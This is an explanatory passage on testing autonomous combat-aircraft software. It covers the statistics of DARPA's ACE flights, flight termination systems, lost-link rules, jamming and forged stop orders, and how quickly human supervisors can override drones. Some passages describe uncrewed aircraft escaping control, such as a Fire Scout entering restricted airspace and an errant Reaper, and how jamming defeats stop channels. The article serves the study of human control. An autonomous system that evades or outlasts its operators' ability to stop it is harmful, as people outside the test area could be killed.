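The Air Force stated in writing that no safety pilot had to switch off the software during the September dogfights, so that claim is well supported. The broader claim, that none had to on any of the 21 flights, is plausible but less certain, because it comes from reporters' paraphrases of a single press briefing in April 2024.

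Either way, the claim leaves out automatic trips. If the software flew towards a limit and a trip disconnected it first, the pilot would have had no reason to touch the switch. Gray, a safety pilot for ACE, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they improve, but the published part of his interview doesn't include the number of trips on the ACE flights. DARPA and the Air Force do not appear to have published a technical paper that counts trips, pilot disconnections or near-violations of the rules. Such a paper would be more useful than another statement that nothing went wrong, because a jet that tripped 40 times could have the same clean record as one that never tripped.

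### What 21 clean flights can show

Suppose the broader claim is true and all 21 flights passed without a safety pilot stepping in. The arithmetic behind the 299-trial requirement also works in reverse. If the flights are independent, the highest failure rate that still gives $n$ clean flights a 5% chance is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 21 flights, $0.05^{1/21}$ is about 0.867, so $p_{\max}$ is about 13%. Testers can claim, with 95% confidence, that the software fails on no more than about one flight in eight. Dividing 3 by the number of flights without a failure gives a quick estimate, which here is 14%.

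| Clean trials | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The true rate may be far lower than 13%. But software that needed rescuing on one flight in 20 would have a 34% chance of completing 21 flights without a rescue, so the record cannot rule out a rate that high.

The formula also assumes that every flight tests the same thing. In ACE, four developers supplied software, and engineers changed it almost daily. If the failure rate on flight $i$ is $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these rates, the chance of a clean record is

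$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i) \;\le\; (1-\bar p)^n$$

The inequality means that the 13% limit still holds for the average of all the versions flown. But the limit provides almost no information about the last version, the one an air force would want to use. If the software had been perfect on the first 20 flights and the version on the last flight failed 95% of the time, the chance of a clean record would still have been 5%.

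The build-up makes the flights even less alike. In December the software faced only simulated opponents, which it could not have hit, so those flights don't count as safe encounters with a real F-16. Officials have not published the number of September flights. If there were seven, the limit for those flights alone would be 35%.

### Getting more from a few flights

A tester might object that flights are the wrong unit, since each one contains many test points. Singletary and colleagues got 14 from five flights on the same aircraft. If each of the 21 ACE flights had contained ten engagements, the total would be 210, and a clean record would bring the limit down to 1.4%. Engagements on one flight share the same weather, crew and often the same software, however, so they are not independent. Statisticians have a rough correction for this:

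$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of flights, $m$ is the number of engagements on each flight, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same flight, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With a correlation of 0.3, the 210 engagements give as much information as about 57 independent ones, and the limit is about 5%. Testers would have to estimate the correlation, which is difficult when nothing has failed.

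Evidence from before the flights can also count. In a Bayesian calculation, testers start with a belief about the failure rate and update it as results come in. Suppose they start by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then run $N$ simulations without a failure. They give each simulation a weight $w$, the fraction of a real flight that they think it is worth. After $n$ clean flights, they can be 95% sure that the rate is below

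$$1 - 0.05^{1/(1+n+wN)}$$

With 21 flights and no simulations, the answer is 12.7%, close to the earlier figure. If the testers add 10,000 clean simulations and count each as a hundredth of a flight, it falls to 2.4%. If they count each as a thousandth, it is 8.9%. The result depends mostly on the weight, and only a record of simulator predictions that matched real flights would justify a high one. To choose the weight, testers would need ACE's unpublished differences between simulation and flight.

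Testers can often learn the most by recording how close each trial came to failing. Suppose the minimum allowed separation is 1,000 feet, and 21 passes have an average separation of 2,400 feet with a standard deviation of 400 feet. The average is 3.5 standard deviations above the limit. If the distances follow a bell curve, standard tables show that 3.26 standard deviations is enough for 21 passes to establish, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 pass in 100 would break the limit. Testers who recorded only whether each pass was safe or unsafe would need 299 passes, all of them safe, to support the same claim.

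The bell curve is a strong assumption because it uses ordinary passes to predict extreme ones. If the software occasionally lost track of its opponent, the resulting pass might be nothing like the other 21. All the measurements also have to come from one version of the software in similar conditions. Even so, this is the most practical way to get strong evidence from a few dozen flights, and it needs only data that a test aircraft already records. The only such measurement publicly available for ACE is the closest pass, at 2,000 feet.

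Valpiani said in DARPA's video that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems, according to The War Zone. He did not present the flights as proof that the software was ready for service.

### New aircraft and real sensors

After the September dogfights, Kendall rode in the X-62A on 2 May 2024 while software flew it. In 2025 students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project in which software tried to dodge simulated missiles. According to Aerospace America, the team trained dozens of programs, moved the best ones through increasingly detailed simulators, and flew at least five of them on about half a dozen flights. Each attempt ended when the aircraft dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit, and the crew then took over.

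On one flight, the software banked right and pushed to go left, instead of banking left and pulling. The manoeuvre surprised the crew and lifted them out of their seats, but it is more useful to compare it with what the software did in the simulator than with what the crew expected. If the software did the same thing there, the simulator was a better guide than the pilots' intuition. If it did something else, the team had found a gap between simulation and flight. Lockheed Martin was also testing algorithms that monitor how well the software repeats its simulated performance in the air, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Such algorithms could make this comparison routine.

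European companies have flown a similar experiment on a frontline fighter. In June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that Centaur, software from the German company Helsing, had controlled a Gripen E with a pilot aboard on three flights between 28 May and 3 June. The software manoeuvred the jet for combat beyond visual range and signalled when the pilot should fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D. The flights show that the software can work on a frontline jet, but even if all three had succeeded, its failure rate could still be as high as 63%.

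The American successor to ACE is AI Reinforcements (AIR), a DARPA programme for combat beyond visual range between groups of aircraft. It uses ordinary F-16s fitted with a kit called VENOM, which lets a pilot use a switch to hand control to the software and take it back. The team tested the modified aircraft before the software, as the Test Pilot School had in 2022. *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (King, 2026) reports that the first flights, in June 2026, checked that the jets worked safely. The software took control in July, on a flight that a test pilot began and ended by hand.

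Valpiani, who by then managed AIR, described the planned build-up to Aerospace America. The software will start with basic dogfighting, then fight single opponents at increasing distances, from within visual range to beyond it. It will then fight two against two and later four against four, which new human pilots may need one to two years to master. At some point the software will also face electronic warfare.

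On the VENOM jets, the software also has to use the same sensors as a human pilot, whereas on the X-62A it received its opponent's data directly. The X-62A kept 2,000 feet away from an F-16 when it was sent the F-16's exact position, but a jet may not keep that distance when its radar is jammed or has lost the target. The ACE record is therefore weak evidence of how the software will behave in AIR, and AIR is right to go back to basic manoeuvres instead of resuming where ACE stopped.

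DARPA's *AIR* says the agency intends to move the software from crewed F-16s to an uncrewed combat aircraft. AFRL has already taken that step with software from its own programme, which flew an uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie over the ranges at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* says the flight proved a "multi-layer safety framework". Nobody aboard such a jet can switch the software off, so automatic protections and the radio link have to replace the safety pilot.

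## Testing who can stop the aircraft, and what it does when the link fails

An order to stop an uncrewed jet has to come by radio or from equipment on board. Testers have to check both kinds of order and what the jet does when no order can reach it.

### From cancelling an attack to ending the flight

The table lists several ways operators can stop an uncrewed jet, from the mildest to the most drastic. It gives a typical arrangement for each, though programmes differ.

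| Action | Who or what can order it | Channel | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the engagement but keep flying | The supervising pilot or ground operator, or software at a preset limit | Mission data link, or onboard | Send the order at different moments of a simulated attack and find the last one that still prevents a launch |
| Hold, usually by circling | An operator, or a timer after the link fails | Mission data link, or onboard | Check the jet's position, height and fuel as it circles |
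| Return to base | An operator, a lost-link timer or a low-fuel limit | Mission data link, or onboard | Give the order from many places and check that each route home avoids closed airspace |
| Divert to another airfield | An operator, or software that finds the planned landing unsafe | Mission data link, or onboard | Simulate a blocked runway, then land at the other airfield |
| Terminate the flight | Range safety staff, or an automatic fail-safe | Separate radio link, or onboard | Test the parts on the ground, then the whole chain with a harmless substitute for the final device |

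Cancelling an attack has become a practical matter for CCAs now that one has fired a missile. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reports that the jet fired at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. A digital target lets testers rehearse cancelling an attack without endangering another aircraft. They could send the order before the weapons bay opens, while it is open, and just before the missile leaves. Stopping the missile after launch is a different function and needs its own test.

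Testers also need to know whose order takes priority. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time. If a ground operator can also command the drone, a test should cover what happens when the pilot orders it to attack and the ground operator orders it to return. Another test should check whether the handover between them leaves a few seconds with nobody in control.

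### The X-47B breaks off a landing

The U.S. Navy's X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet, landed twice on the carrier USS George H.W. Bush on 10 July 2013. On its third approach, it was about four miles behind the ship, with its wheels and hook down, when a system check found a computer fault, according to The Aviationist (2013). Two of its three navigation computers had detected that the third had failed. The jet pulled up by itself and waited for an operator's instructions, according to sUAS News' *X-47B aborted third landing attempt* (2013), and the testers sent it to an airfield at Wallops Island, Virginia. *Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013) reports instead that someone told the jet to abort, but The Aviationist relays the Navy's account that no human intervened.

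NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase* lists five planned tests of the jet's ability to break off an approach, alongside nine touch-and-go landings and the two full landings. The planned tests had evidently prepared the jet well enough for a real fault. But the team had rehearsed the diversion that followed less thoroughly, because the Navy had never operated the X-47B from a diversion airfield before.

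The fault was also easy to detect, because two healthy computers could expose the faulty one. If all three had shared a software error, they might have given the same wrong position. A few days later a second X-47B abandoned its only attempt, so the programme finished with two landings from four tries (Ewing, 2013, *Navy Wraps Drone Test After 2 Landings, 2 Aborts*). Both jets that broke off landed safely ashore.

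An aircraft needs a working autopilot to hold, return or divert. In April 2026 a YFQ-42 crashed because of a fault in its newly designed autopilot, as the president of its manufacturer explained in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. If a jet with such a fault is heading for a town, range staff need a way to bring it down that does not depend on the autopilot.

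### Flight termination

A flight termination system ends a flight permanently. American test ranges share a standard for these systems, RCC 319, and the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) is its latest edition. The standard applies only when a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs such a system. Range safety staff, not the programme that owns the aircraft, operate the system's controls.

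The standard suggests that terminating an aircraft's flight by moving the control surfaces so that it falls out of controlled flight may be preferable to using explosives. Either way, the action must be irrevocable, and the aircraft must come down inside an area that the range has evacuated. Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the action, during which a jet flying at 200 m/s covers 50 m. The range also has to allow for delays in tracking, displays and the safety officer's reaction.

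The flight termination system must have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, with 95% confidence. Showing this through flights alone would take 2,995 terminations without a failure, and each would destroy a jet.

The Range Commanders Council therefore accepts compliance with its rules as proof. Engineers follow the design requirements, test the components under conditions harsher than normal service, and check the complete system before flight. For example, sample units of an electronic part for a single flight go through at least 24 temperature cycles, typically between −34°C and 71°C. An American rule for space launches in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same reliability figure and also required a statistical model that accounted for storage, transport and handling.

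Redundancy makes the figure achievable. If engineers run 99 bench trials of one termination chain, from receiver to final device, without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 3% of the time. If a jet carries two such chains and they fail independently, both will fail together less than $0.03^2 = 0.0009$ of the time, within the limit of 0.001.

That calculation no longer holds if the chains share a weakness. If each fails 3% of the time and 5% of those failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire, the shared failures alone occur 0.15% of the time. The standard therefore calls for separate power sources, cables and connectors, and for physical distance between the chains where the vehicle has room. For a remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, it allows one independent termination chain plus the ordinary command link, but the independent chain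 must take priority.

The 0.999 is a prediction about equipment and does not cover the people using it. According to a press summary by HeliHub (2011), the head of the Pentagon's operational test office reported that a tap of the space bar could start the self-destruct sequence on the Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. Testers might find that problem by watching an operator at the keyboard, but not by heating and cooling a receiver.

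Away from a test range, a crew may have to end a flight using the ordinary controls. In June 2020 an MQ-9 Reaper over Africa developed a severe fuel leak, and its crew flew it into the ground as hard as possible to prevent its recovery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Crew Ordered to Crash MQ-9 in Africa in June 2020*. The crew could do this because they still had a radio link to the aircraft.

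### What the jet does when nobody can reach it

Radio links fail for ordinary reasons, such as a hill between the antennas or a broken ground station, so an uncrewed aircraft carries instructions for a lost link. Typically, a timer starts when the expected messages stop arriving. When it runs out, the aircraft climbs or circles to try to regain contact. If that fails, it follows a stored route home and lands, or flies to a place where it can crash safely. A geofence can stop the route from crossing a border.

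A short timer causes false alarms. Suppose a flight has 20 link outages whose lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 2 seconds. The chance that an outage outlasts a timer of $T$ seconds is then $e^{-T/2}$. A 2-second timer would run out about seven times per flight, while a 10-second timer would run out on about one flight in eight. But in those 10 seconds, a jet at 200 m/s flies 2 km while nobody can redirect it.

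Attacks already under way when the link fails need their own rule. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its limits to end it or ask the operator, and without a link the jet can only end it. If the attack is still within its limits, the jet can finish attacking targets an operator has already selected and still meet the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, but picking new targets would make it an autonomous one. A programme may choose a stricter rule and have the jet abandon every attack when the link fails. Otherwise, the commander has to accept that nobody can cancel the attack until the link returns or the authorised time runs out.

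The Fire Scout's stored instructions failed on 2 August 2010. About 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River, Maryland, operators lost contact with the helicopter. It should have returned to base but flew about 20 nautical miles in the wrong direction and entered restricted airspace around Washington, according to FlightGlobal (2010). CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that it was about 40 miles from the city, and that controllers brought it back about 20 minutes after losing contact. They switched to another ground control station to do this. The Navy blamed a software fault, restricted operations and wrote a correction. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that an operator's action also contributed.

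The Navy pointed out that the aircraft had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident, but flying with a working link does not test the instructions for losing it. If the link had failed long enough to trigger those instructions only ten times in those hours, ten successes would have been compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. Testers should count lost links instead of flight hours, and deliberately cause enough of them to estimate how often the instructions fail. Losing the link was a real risk for this aircraft. More than a year after the incident, DOT&E, the operational test office, still listed the data link's reliability among the problems to correct before the Navy fielded the system widely.

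Operators lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan on 13 September 2009. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, a crewed aircraft brought it down while it was on course to leave the country. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), citing leaked Pentagon documents reported by the New York Times, adds that the Reaper was heading for Tajikistan and that repeated attempts to regain control had failed. In that account, an F-15E fired a missile that knocked out the Reaper's engine, and the operator then regained control at the last minute and steered it into a mountainside.

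Neither account explains why the Reaper held that course, so it is unclear which test was missing. But the Air Force could not rely on the aircraft to stay inside the border, and the Air Force's last means of stopping the Reaper was another aircraft. A fighter happened to be close enough, but an uncrewed jet as fast as a fighter would be much harder to intercept in time.

Two accidents with the MQ-1B Predator point to gaps in simpler lost-link tests. The U.S. Air Force found that a fuel leak on one Predator caught fire in June 2015 and damaged its electrical system, data link and flight controls, so it could not fly its lost-link route. A test that only switches off the radio would not have revealed this risk. In 2017 another Predator lost its link while operating normally at 13,000 feet. Radar controllers and a fighter could not find it with certainty near its stored route. Investigators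 had not found the wreckage by the end of their investigation and could not tell whether the aircraft had followed its instructions. A test aircraft therefore needs a way to report its position without using the mission link.

### Cutting the link on purpose

Testers can look for such problems with failure-path testing, which means deliberately causing a fault and following its effects through the system. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists faults to try, including slow or broken networks, computer crashes, full memory and invalid commands. In fuzz testing, a program sends many malformed inputs to see whether any cause problems. Testers then check whether the software records the fault, recovers or switches to a fallback, and loses abilities gradually instead of all at once. The guidebook recommends automating these tests and repeating them after each software change.

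The example below continues the earlier one, in which a commander authorises an attack within ten minutes and inside a 60 km by 40 km block of airspace. The operator approves only A of two digital targets, A and B. The jet carries a simulated missile and treats the link as lost after 5 seconds without a signal. The programme's rules allow the jet to finish an approved attack without a link. All the numbers are invented.

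| What the testers do | Expected response | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link before the operator approves A | Go to the holding point | No launch, and the turn begins within 2 seconds of the timer running out |
| Cut it after approval, with time to finish | Attack A, then go to the holding point | No launch at B, and the simulated missile stays inside the block and the ten minutes |
| Cut it after approval, then move A out of the block | Break off and go to the holding point | The jet breaks off within 2 seconds of the range's tracking showing that it cannot finish within its limits |
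| Cut it halfway through a "cancel" message | Reject the fragment and apply the lost-link rule | The log shows the rejection, and the jet meets the criterion for that stage of the attack |
| Cut it just after the simulated launch | Go to the holding point | No second launch |
| Restore it after 30 seconds, with old orders waiting | Discard the old orders and report the jet's status | The jet obeys no old order, and a new "cancel" works within 2 seconds |
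| Send a forged "return" order during the outage | Ignore it | The course does not change, and the log shows the attempt |

The most troubling case is an interrupted "cancel" message, because the jet may carry out an attack that its operator has tried to stop. The programme could treat any fragment of a message as a cancellation, but then an enemy could stop attacks by garbling routine messages. Someone should approve the rule before the test, because testers who have already seen what the jet did may be tempted to call it correct.

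Passing each row 29 times without a failure would take 203 runs and would rule out only failure rates of 1 in 10 or higher for each row. When the link is cut also matters. Suppose a software fault appears only if the link fails during one 50-millisecond step in a 60-second attack. A cut at a random moment would hit that step about once in 1,200 runs, and testers would need about 3,600 runs for a 95% chance of hitting it. They can do many of these runs in simulation, or find the moments when the software changes state and cut the link then.

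Testers should also vary how they break the link, because switching off a transmitter produces silence, while a jammer fills the receiver with noise. The Range Commanders Council tells designers to look for faults that would stop the communications system from detecting that it has lost a valid signal. If the receiver treats noise as a valid signal, the timer may never start. The guidebook also warns that injected faults may not capture the complexity of real conditions, and that mapping every path to failure is difficult in a complex system.

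### Jamming and false orders

An enemy can attack the stop channel by blocking genuine orders or sending false ones. Making the jet easier to stop can make false orders more likely to work. Suppose a jet has two receivers that err independently, each missing 3% of genuine stop orders and triggering wrongly on 0.1% of flights. If either receiver can stop the jet alone, the pair misses only 0.09% of genuine orders but triggers wrongly on 0.2% of flights. If both must trigger to stop the jet, the pair misses 5.9% of genuine orders but triggers wrongly on only about one flight in a million.

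An enemy can block both receivers with one jammer, so the errors are not independent. Encryption and authentication can make orders much harder to forge, but they don't prevent jamming. If the jet is designed to stop when it loses the signal, an enemy can stop it by jamming, without breaking any code. If it is designed to carry on instead, jamming can prevent the jet's own side from stopping it.

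The right choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $H$ be the harm if a dangerous jet continues, $L$ the loss if a healthy jet stops needlessly, and $p$ the chance that a silent jet is dangerous. Stopping on silence is better when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+H}$$

If a runaway jet would do 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, the threshold is 1%. On a test range, a needless stop may destroy an aircraft, but failing to stop a runaway jet could kill people outside the evacuated area. In combat, $L$ may include a lost battle or the death of a pilot whom the jet was protecting. If jets stop when they lose contact, the enemy also has more reason to jam them.

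RCC 319 tends to favour stopping the aircraft. It requires an aircraft that pilots itself to have a dedicated termination link, and losing that link must trigger a response that keeps the aircraft inside the evacuated area. To reduce needless terminations, the standard allows some aircraft to use a fail-safe that acts only when both the command link and the termination link have failed.

The combat rules are less specific. Directive 3000.09 requires that operators be able to deactivate weapons and that the weapons withstand enemy countermeasures, which would include jamming. The Department of Defense also requires that they be protected against tampering and interference by unauthorised parties. The directive's main provisions do not rank these aims, so programmes have to resolve any conflict between them in their designs.

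A reasonable compromise is for the jet to lose permissions in stages. When the link fails, it stops accepting new targets, finishes an approved attack only within its original limits, and then goes home. A jammer can limit what the jet does but cannot make it crash or abandon an attack immediately. The drawback is that nobody can cancel the attack while the link is down, for up to ten minutes in the example. A commander can shorten that period by authorising less time.

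Controlling the jet from a nearby fighter could also make the link harder to jam. With the same transmitter and antennas, a signal from 20 km away arrives 100 times as strong as one from 200 km, so a jammer needs about 100 times the power to block it. The Air Force does not appear to have published the CCA's lost-link rules, so outsiders cannot tell which compromise it has chosen.

A jet that carries a range's termination system may also respond to a lost link differently than it would in combat. Testers can reduce this difference by loading the combat rules and jamming only the mission link, while safety staff keep the termination link open. They still would not see how the jet behaves with every link jammed, and that flight would be hard to approve on most ranges.

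## Testing whether a person can step in in time

To test human override, testers have to start the clock when the software makes a bad choice. This is earlier than in tests of the stop equipment, where they start it when somebody presses a button. The supervisor has to notice the bad choice, work out what the jet is doing, decide what it should do instead, and send the order before the harm is irreversible.

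### Timing each step

Testers can measure each step separately, usually in a simulator, by planting faults in the software's behaviour.

| Step | What to measure | What can spoil the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Share of planted faults detected, and time from the fault to the first response | The supervisor expects a fault |
| Understand | Whether the supervisor can say what the jet is doing and will do next when testers pause the simulation | Testers ask afterwards, when the supervisor knows the outcome |
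| Decide | Time taken, share of correct choices, and interventions against sound behaviour | Testers score only the runs with faults |
| Act | Time from touching the control to a change in the jet's behaviour, and wrong inputs | The clock stops when the message leaves the cockpit |

Eye tracking helps with the first step because it records when the supervisor looked at the jet or its symbol. But people can look straight at a warning without taking it in, so testers also need a response or an answer from the supervisor. They should also measure workload, through ratings, heart rate or performance on a second task, because a supervisor with nothing else to do will respond much faster than one who is also flying a fighter.

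The times add up to a distance. If $v$ is the speed at which two aircraft close, and $t_n$, $t_d$ and $t_l$ are the times to notice, to understand and decide, and to get the order through the link, the aircraft close by

$$d = v\,(t_n + t_d + t_l)$$

An aircraft flying at 600 m/s travels 3.6 km if the operator takes 3 seconds to notice a problem and 2 to decide what to do, and the link adds 1 second. The other rows in this table use invented but plausible times.

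| Situation | Closing speed | Notice | Decide | Link | Distance used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing an aircraft from behind | 150 m/s | 3 s | 2 s | 1 s | 0.9 km |
| Head-on, alert supervisor in a nearby fighter | 600 m/s | 1 s | 1 s | 0.2 s | 1.3 km |
| Head-on, basic case | 600 m/s | 3 s | 2 s | 1 s | 3.6 km |
| Missile closing on an aircraft | 1,200 m/s | 3 s | 2 s | 1 s | 7.2 km |
| Head-on, supervisor busy with other work | 600 m/s | 10 s | 4 s | 1 s | 9.0 km |

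The jet also needs time to respond. It can cancel a launch almost at once, but swerving 300 m to avoid a collision takes about 3.5 seconds in a 5 g turn, and in that time the two aircraft get roughly another 2 km closer. In the basic case, the software's mistake must therefore be visible while the aircraft are still more than 5.5 km apart.

The slowest responses matter most, and an average doesn't show them. Suppose the total time averages 6 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, and the supervisor has 8 seconds before the harm is done. If the times follow a bell curve, 84% of the orders arrive in time. If the supervisor also detects only 90% of the faults, the override works in about 76% of cases. For 99% of the orders to arrive in time, the supervisor would need 10.7 seconds, in which an aircraft flying at 600 m/s travels 6.4 km. Real response times also tend to include more very slow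 ones than a bell curve predicts.

### Interventions that were not needed

A nervous supervisor can catch nearly every fault by overriding the jet whenever anything looks slightly odd. Suppose the software chooses badly in 1 engagement out of 100, and a supervisor stops 90% of the bad choices but also 5% of the good ones. In 1,000 engagements, the supervisor would make 9 justified interventions and about 50 needless ones. After a few weeks, the supervisor would probably become more reluctant to step in.

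Psychologists describe this trade-off with a measure of how well a person can tell two kinds of event apart:

$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false intervention rate})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The supervisor in the example has a $d'$ of about 2.9. If the same person intervenes less readily, cutting false interventions from 5% to 1%, but gets no better at telling good choices from bad, the detection rate falls from 90% to 73%. A programme that publishes only one of the two rates therefore gives an incomplete result.

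Testing rare faults realistically also takes many engagements. If the supervisor detects all 29 planted faults, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the detection rate is above 90%. At a realistic rate of 1 fault per 100 engagements, planting 29 faults would take about 2,900 engagements. Planting one in every third engagement would reduce that to 87, but the supervisor soon learns to expect them.

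### When to decide before the mission

If the jet can do serious harm before a supervisor can reliably stop it, someone has to decide earlier what it may do. A commander can approve particular targets, restrict the attack to an area and a period, and forbid the jet to fire when a friendly aircraft is near the missile's path. An automatic monitor can enforce a minimum distance. In the example above, a programme that wanted live override to work 99% of the time could not rely on it for choices that first become visible inside 6.4 km in a head-on fight, or inside 1.6 km in a chase at 150 m/s.

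The Test Pilot School could put safety pilots in the X-62A to watch the software, with no radio link to delay them. Even they would have had little time to intervene at the closest pass, when the jets were about a second apart.

A programme can require the jet to get a person's approval before it fires, which is a middle option between live override and limits fixed in advance. If the supervisor responds late, the jet misses its chance to fire, whereas under a rule that lets it fire unless somebody objects, a late response may fail to prevent a wrong attack. Requiring approval is safer for choosing a target, but it is of little use for avoiding a collision, because the jet will keep flying towards the other aircraft while it waits.

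When limits are set in advance, people make the main judgments during planning, so testers should examine that stage too. They could give commanders a set of limits and twenty situations, ask in which ones the jet would attack, and compare the answers with what it does in simulation. Commanders who get several wrong don't understand the limits well enough to have really decided what the jet may do. Even well-understood limits can omit something, such as an airliner straying into the block of airspace, so supervisors still need a way to intervene when there is time.

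### Measuring trust in DARPA's jets

Besides flying dogfights on the X-62A, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program studied how far pilots would trust software with their own aircraft. DARPA wanted a pilot to manage the wider battle while software flew the close fight. For the study, it had Air Force test pilots fly L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory. SoarTech, an AI company, led the first phase, with Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and the Iowa laboratory, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*.

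In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues put nine pilots through nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot carried out a mission management task while monitoring an autonomous agent in a dogfight. The researchers recorded eye movements, workload and task performance, and found that they could collect possible indicators of trust in real time. They left it to future work to sort the measured trust into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust.

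That sorting matters most for override. A pilot who hardly looks at the dogfight may have good reason to trust the software, may trust it too much, or may be too busy to look, and an eye tracker would record much the same thing in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare where the pilot looked with how well the software was flying at the time. Halldale describes this comparison as SoarTech's next step, along with finding sounds or displays that would convey the software's state and planned actions to the pilot.

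*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), partly funded by the DARPA programme, tested a system for directing pilots' attention. Pilots did combat-related tasks during live manoeuvres while simulated autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft. With the system on, their task performance and trust rose and their workload fell. The better performance and lighter workload are encouraging, but more trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable. To test override, the researchers would also have to make the agent fly badly and time the pilots' responses.

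Researchers can also ask people how much they trust a system while they are using it. Hartzler and Scielzo developed such a measure to compare with physiological readings, and found that people under a heavier workload did significantly worse at their task. A pilot's answers do not always predict what the pilot will do. Someone may express doubts about the software and still leave it running because taking over would mean dropping another task.

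Results from these cockpits also apply only partly to uncrewed jets. A pilot aboard an L-29 feels a hard turn immediately, but a pilot supervising a CCA from another aircraft learns about it from a display, after a link delay.

### An F-22 directs a YFQ-44A

Crewed fighters flew alongside both CCA designs in the summer of 2026 but did not control them (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In early October, an F-22 pilot flying with a YFQ-44A gave the drone "high-level tactical directives". The drone's onboard software interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

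According to the Taiwanese journalist 曾 (2026), in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, Anduril added that the two aircraft took off from Edwards and met in the air, and that the pilot sent updated mission plans over a tactical data link. The article also cites Air Force budget documents that describe a tablet as an interim way to control drones from the cockpit while Lockheed Martin develops dedicated controls. None of these accounts identifies the interface the pilot used on this flight.

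More is known about two earlier flights, in which F-22 pilots directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for a CCA. In October 2025 the pilot used a tablet, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In a demonstration announced in February 2026, the pilot used a commercial interface called Bashi to order manoeuvres, change waypoints, set up a patrol and send the drone against airborne threats, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*.

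The October 2026 flight is good evidence that a fighter pilot can direct one drone from the air, but much weaker evidence that the pilot can override it. The published accounts mention no deliberately introduced fault, no order the pilot had to take back, and no measurement of the pilot's workload or of the time between an order and the drone's response. The Air Force plans to use the data in developmental testing and may have measured some of these things without publishing them.

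High-level orders also limit what a pilot can override. If the choices on the screen are "patrol here" and "engage that aircraft", a pilot who dislikes the drone's next turn can only cancel the task or assign a different one. That is enough when the drone has selected the wrong target, but when it is about to cross another aircraft's path, the pilot needs a quick command such as "break away". Testers should time that command separately from a change of task.

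### How many jets one pilot can supervise

The Air Force has not decided how many CCAs one pilot will direct. Proposals from officials and companies range from three to eight per crewed fighter, according to *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). The warning in the title comes from Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, who said on 1 December that operators already faced a "massive cognitive load" that was overwhelming them in real time.

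Researchers have a simple formula for the upper limit, which they call fan-out. If an aircraft can work alone for a time $NT$ before it needs attention, and each period of attention lasts $IT$, one person can handle at most

$$N = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

aircraft. With 40 seconds alone and 10 seconds of attention, the limit is five. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that aircraft spend waiting while the operator is busy, is getting reoriented, or has not realised that they need help. In their simulation, the predicted number of aircraft fell by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost track of the situation. Even when the aircraft handled most things alone and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, this loss of awareness reduced the number by 36%.

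Fan-out is about routine attention, and a pilot who can keep five jets usefully employed may still be far too slow to stop one of them. Suppose the pilot looks at $N$ jets in turn for 10 seconds each, and notices a fault at once if it occurs on the jet being watched. If faults occur at random moments, the average wait before the pilot sees one is

$$\bar t = 10 \times \frac{(N-1)^2}{2N} \text{ seconds}$$

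| Jets supervised | Average wait | Longest wait | Distance closed at 600 m/s in the average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 0 s | 0 km |
| 3 | 6.7 s | 20 s | 4.0 km |
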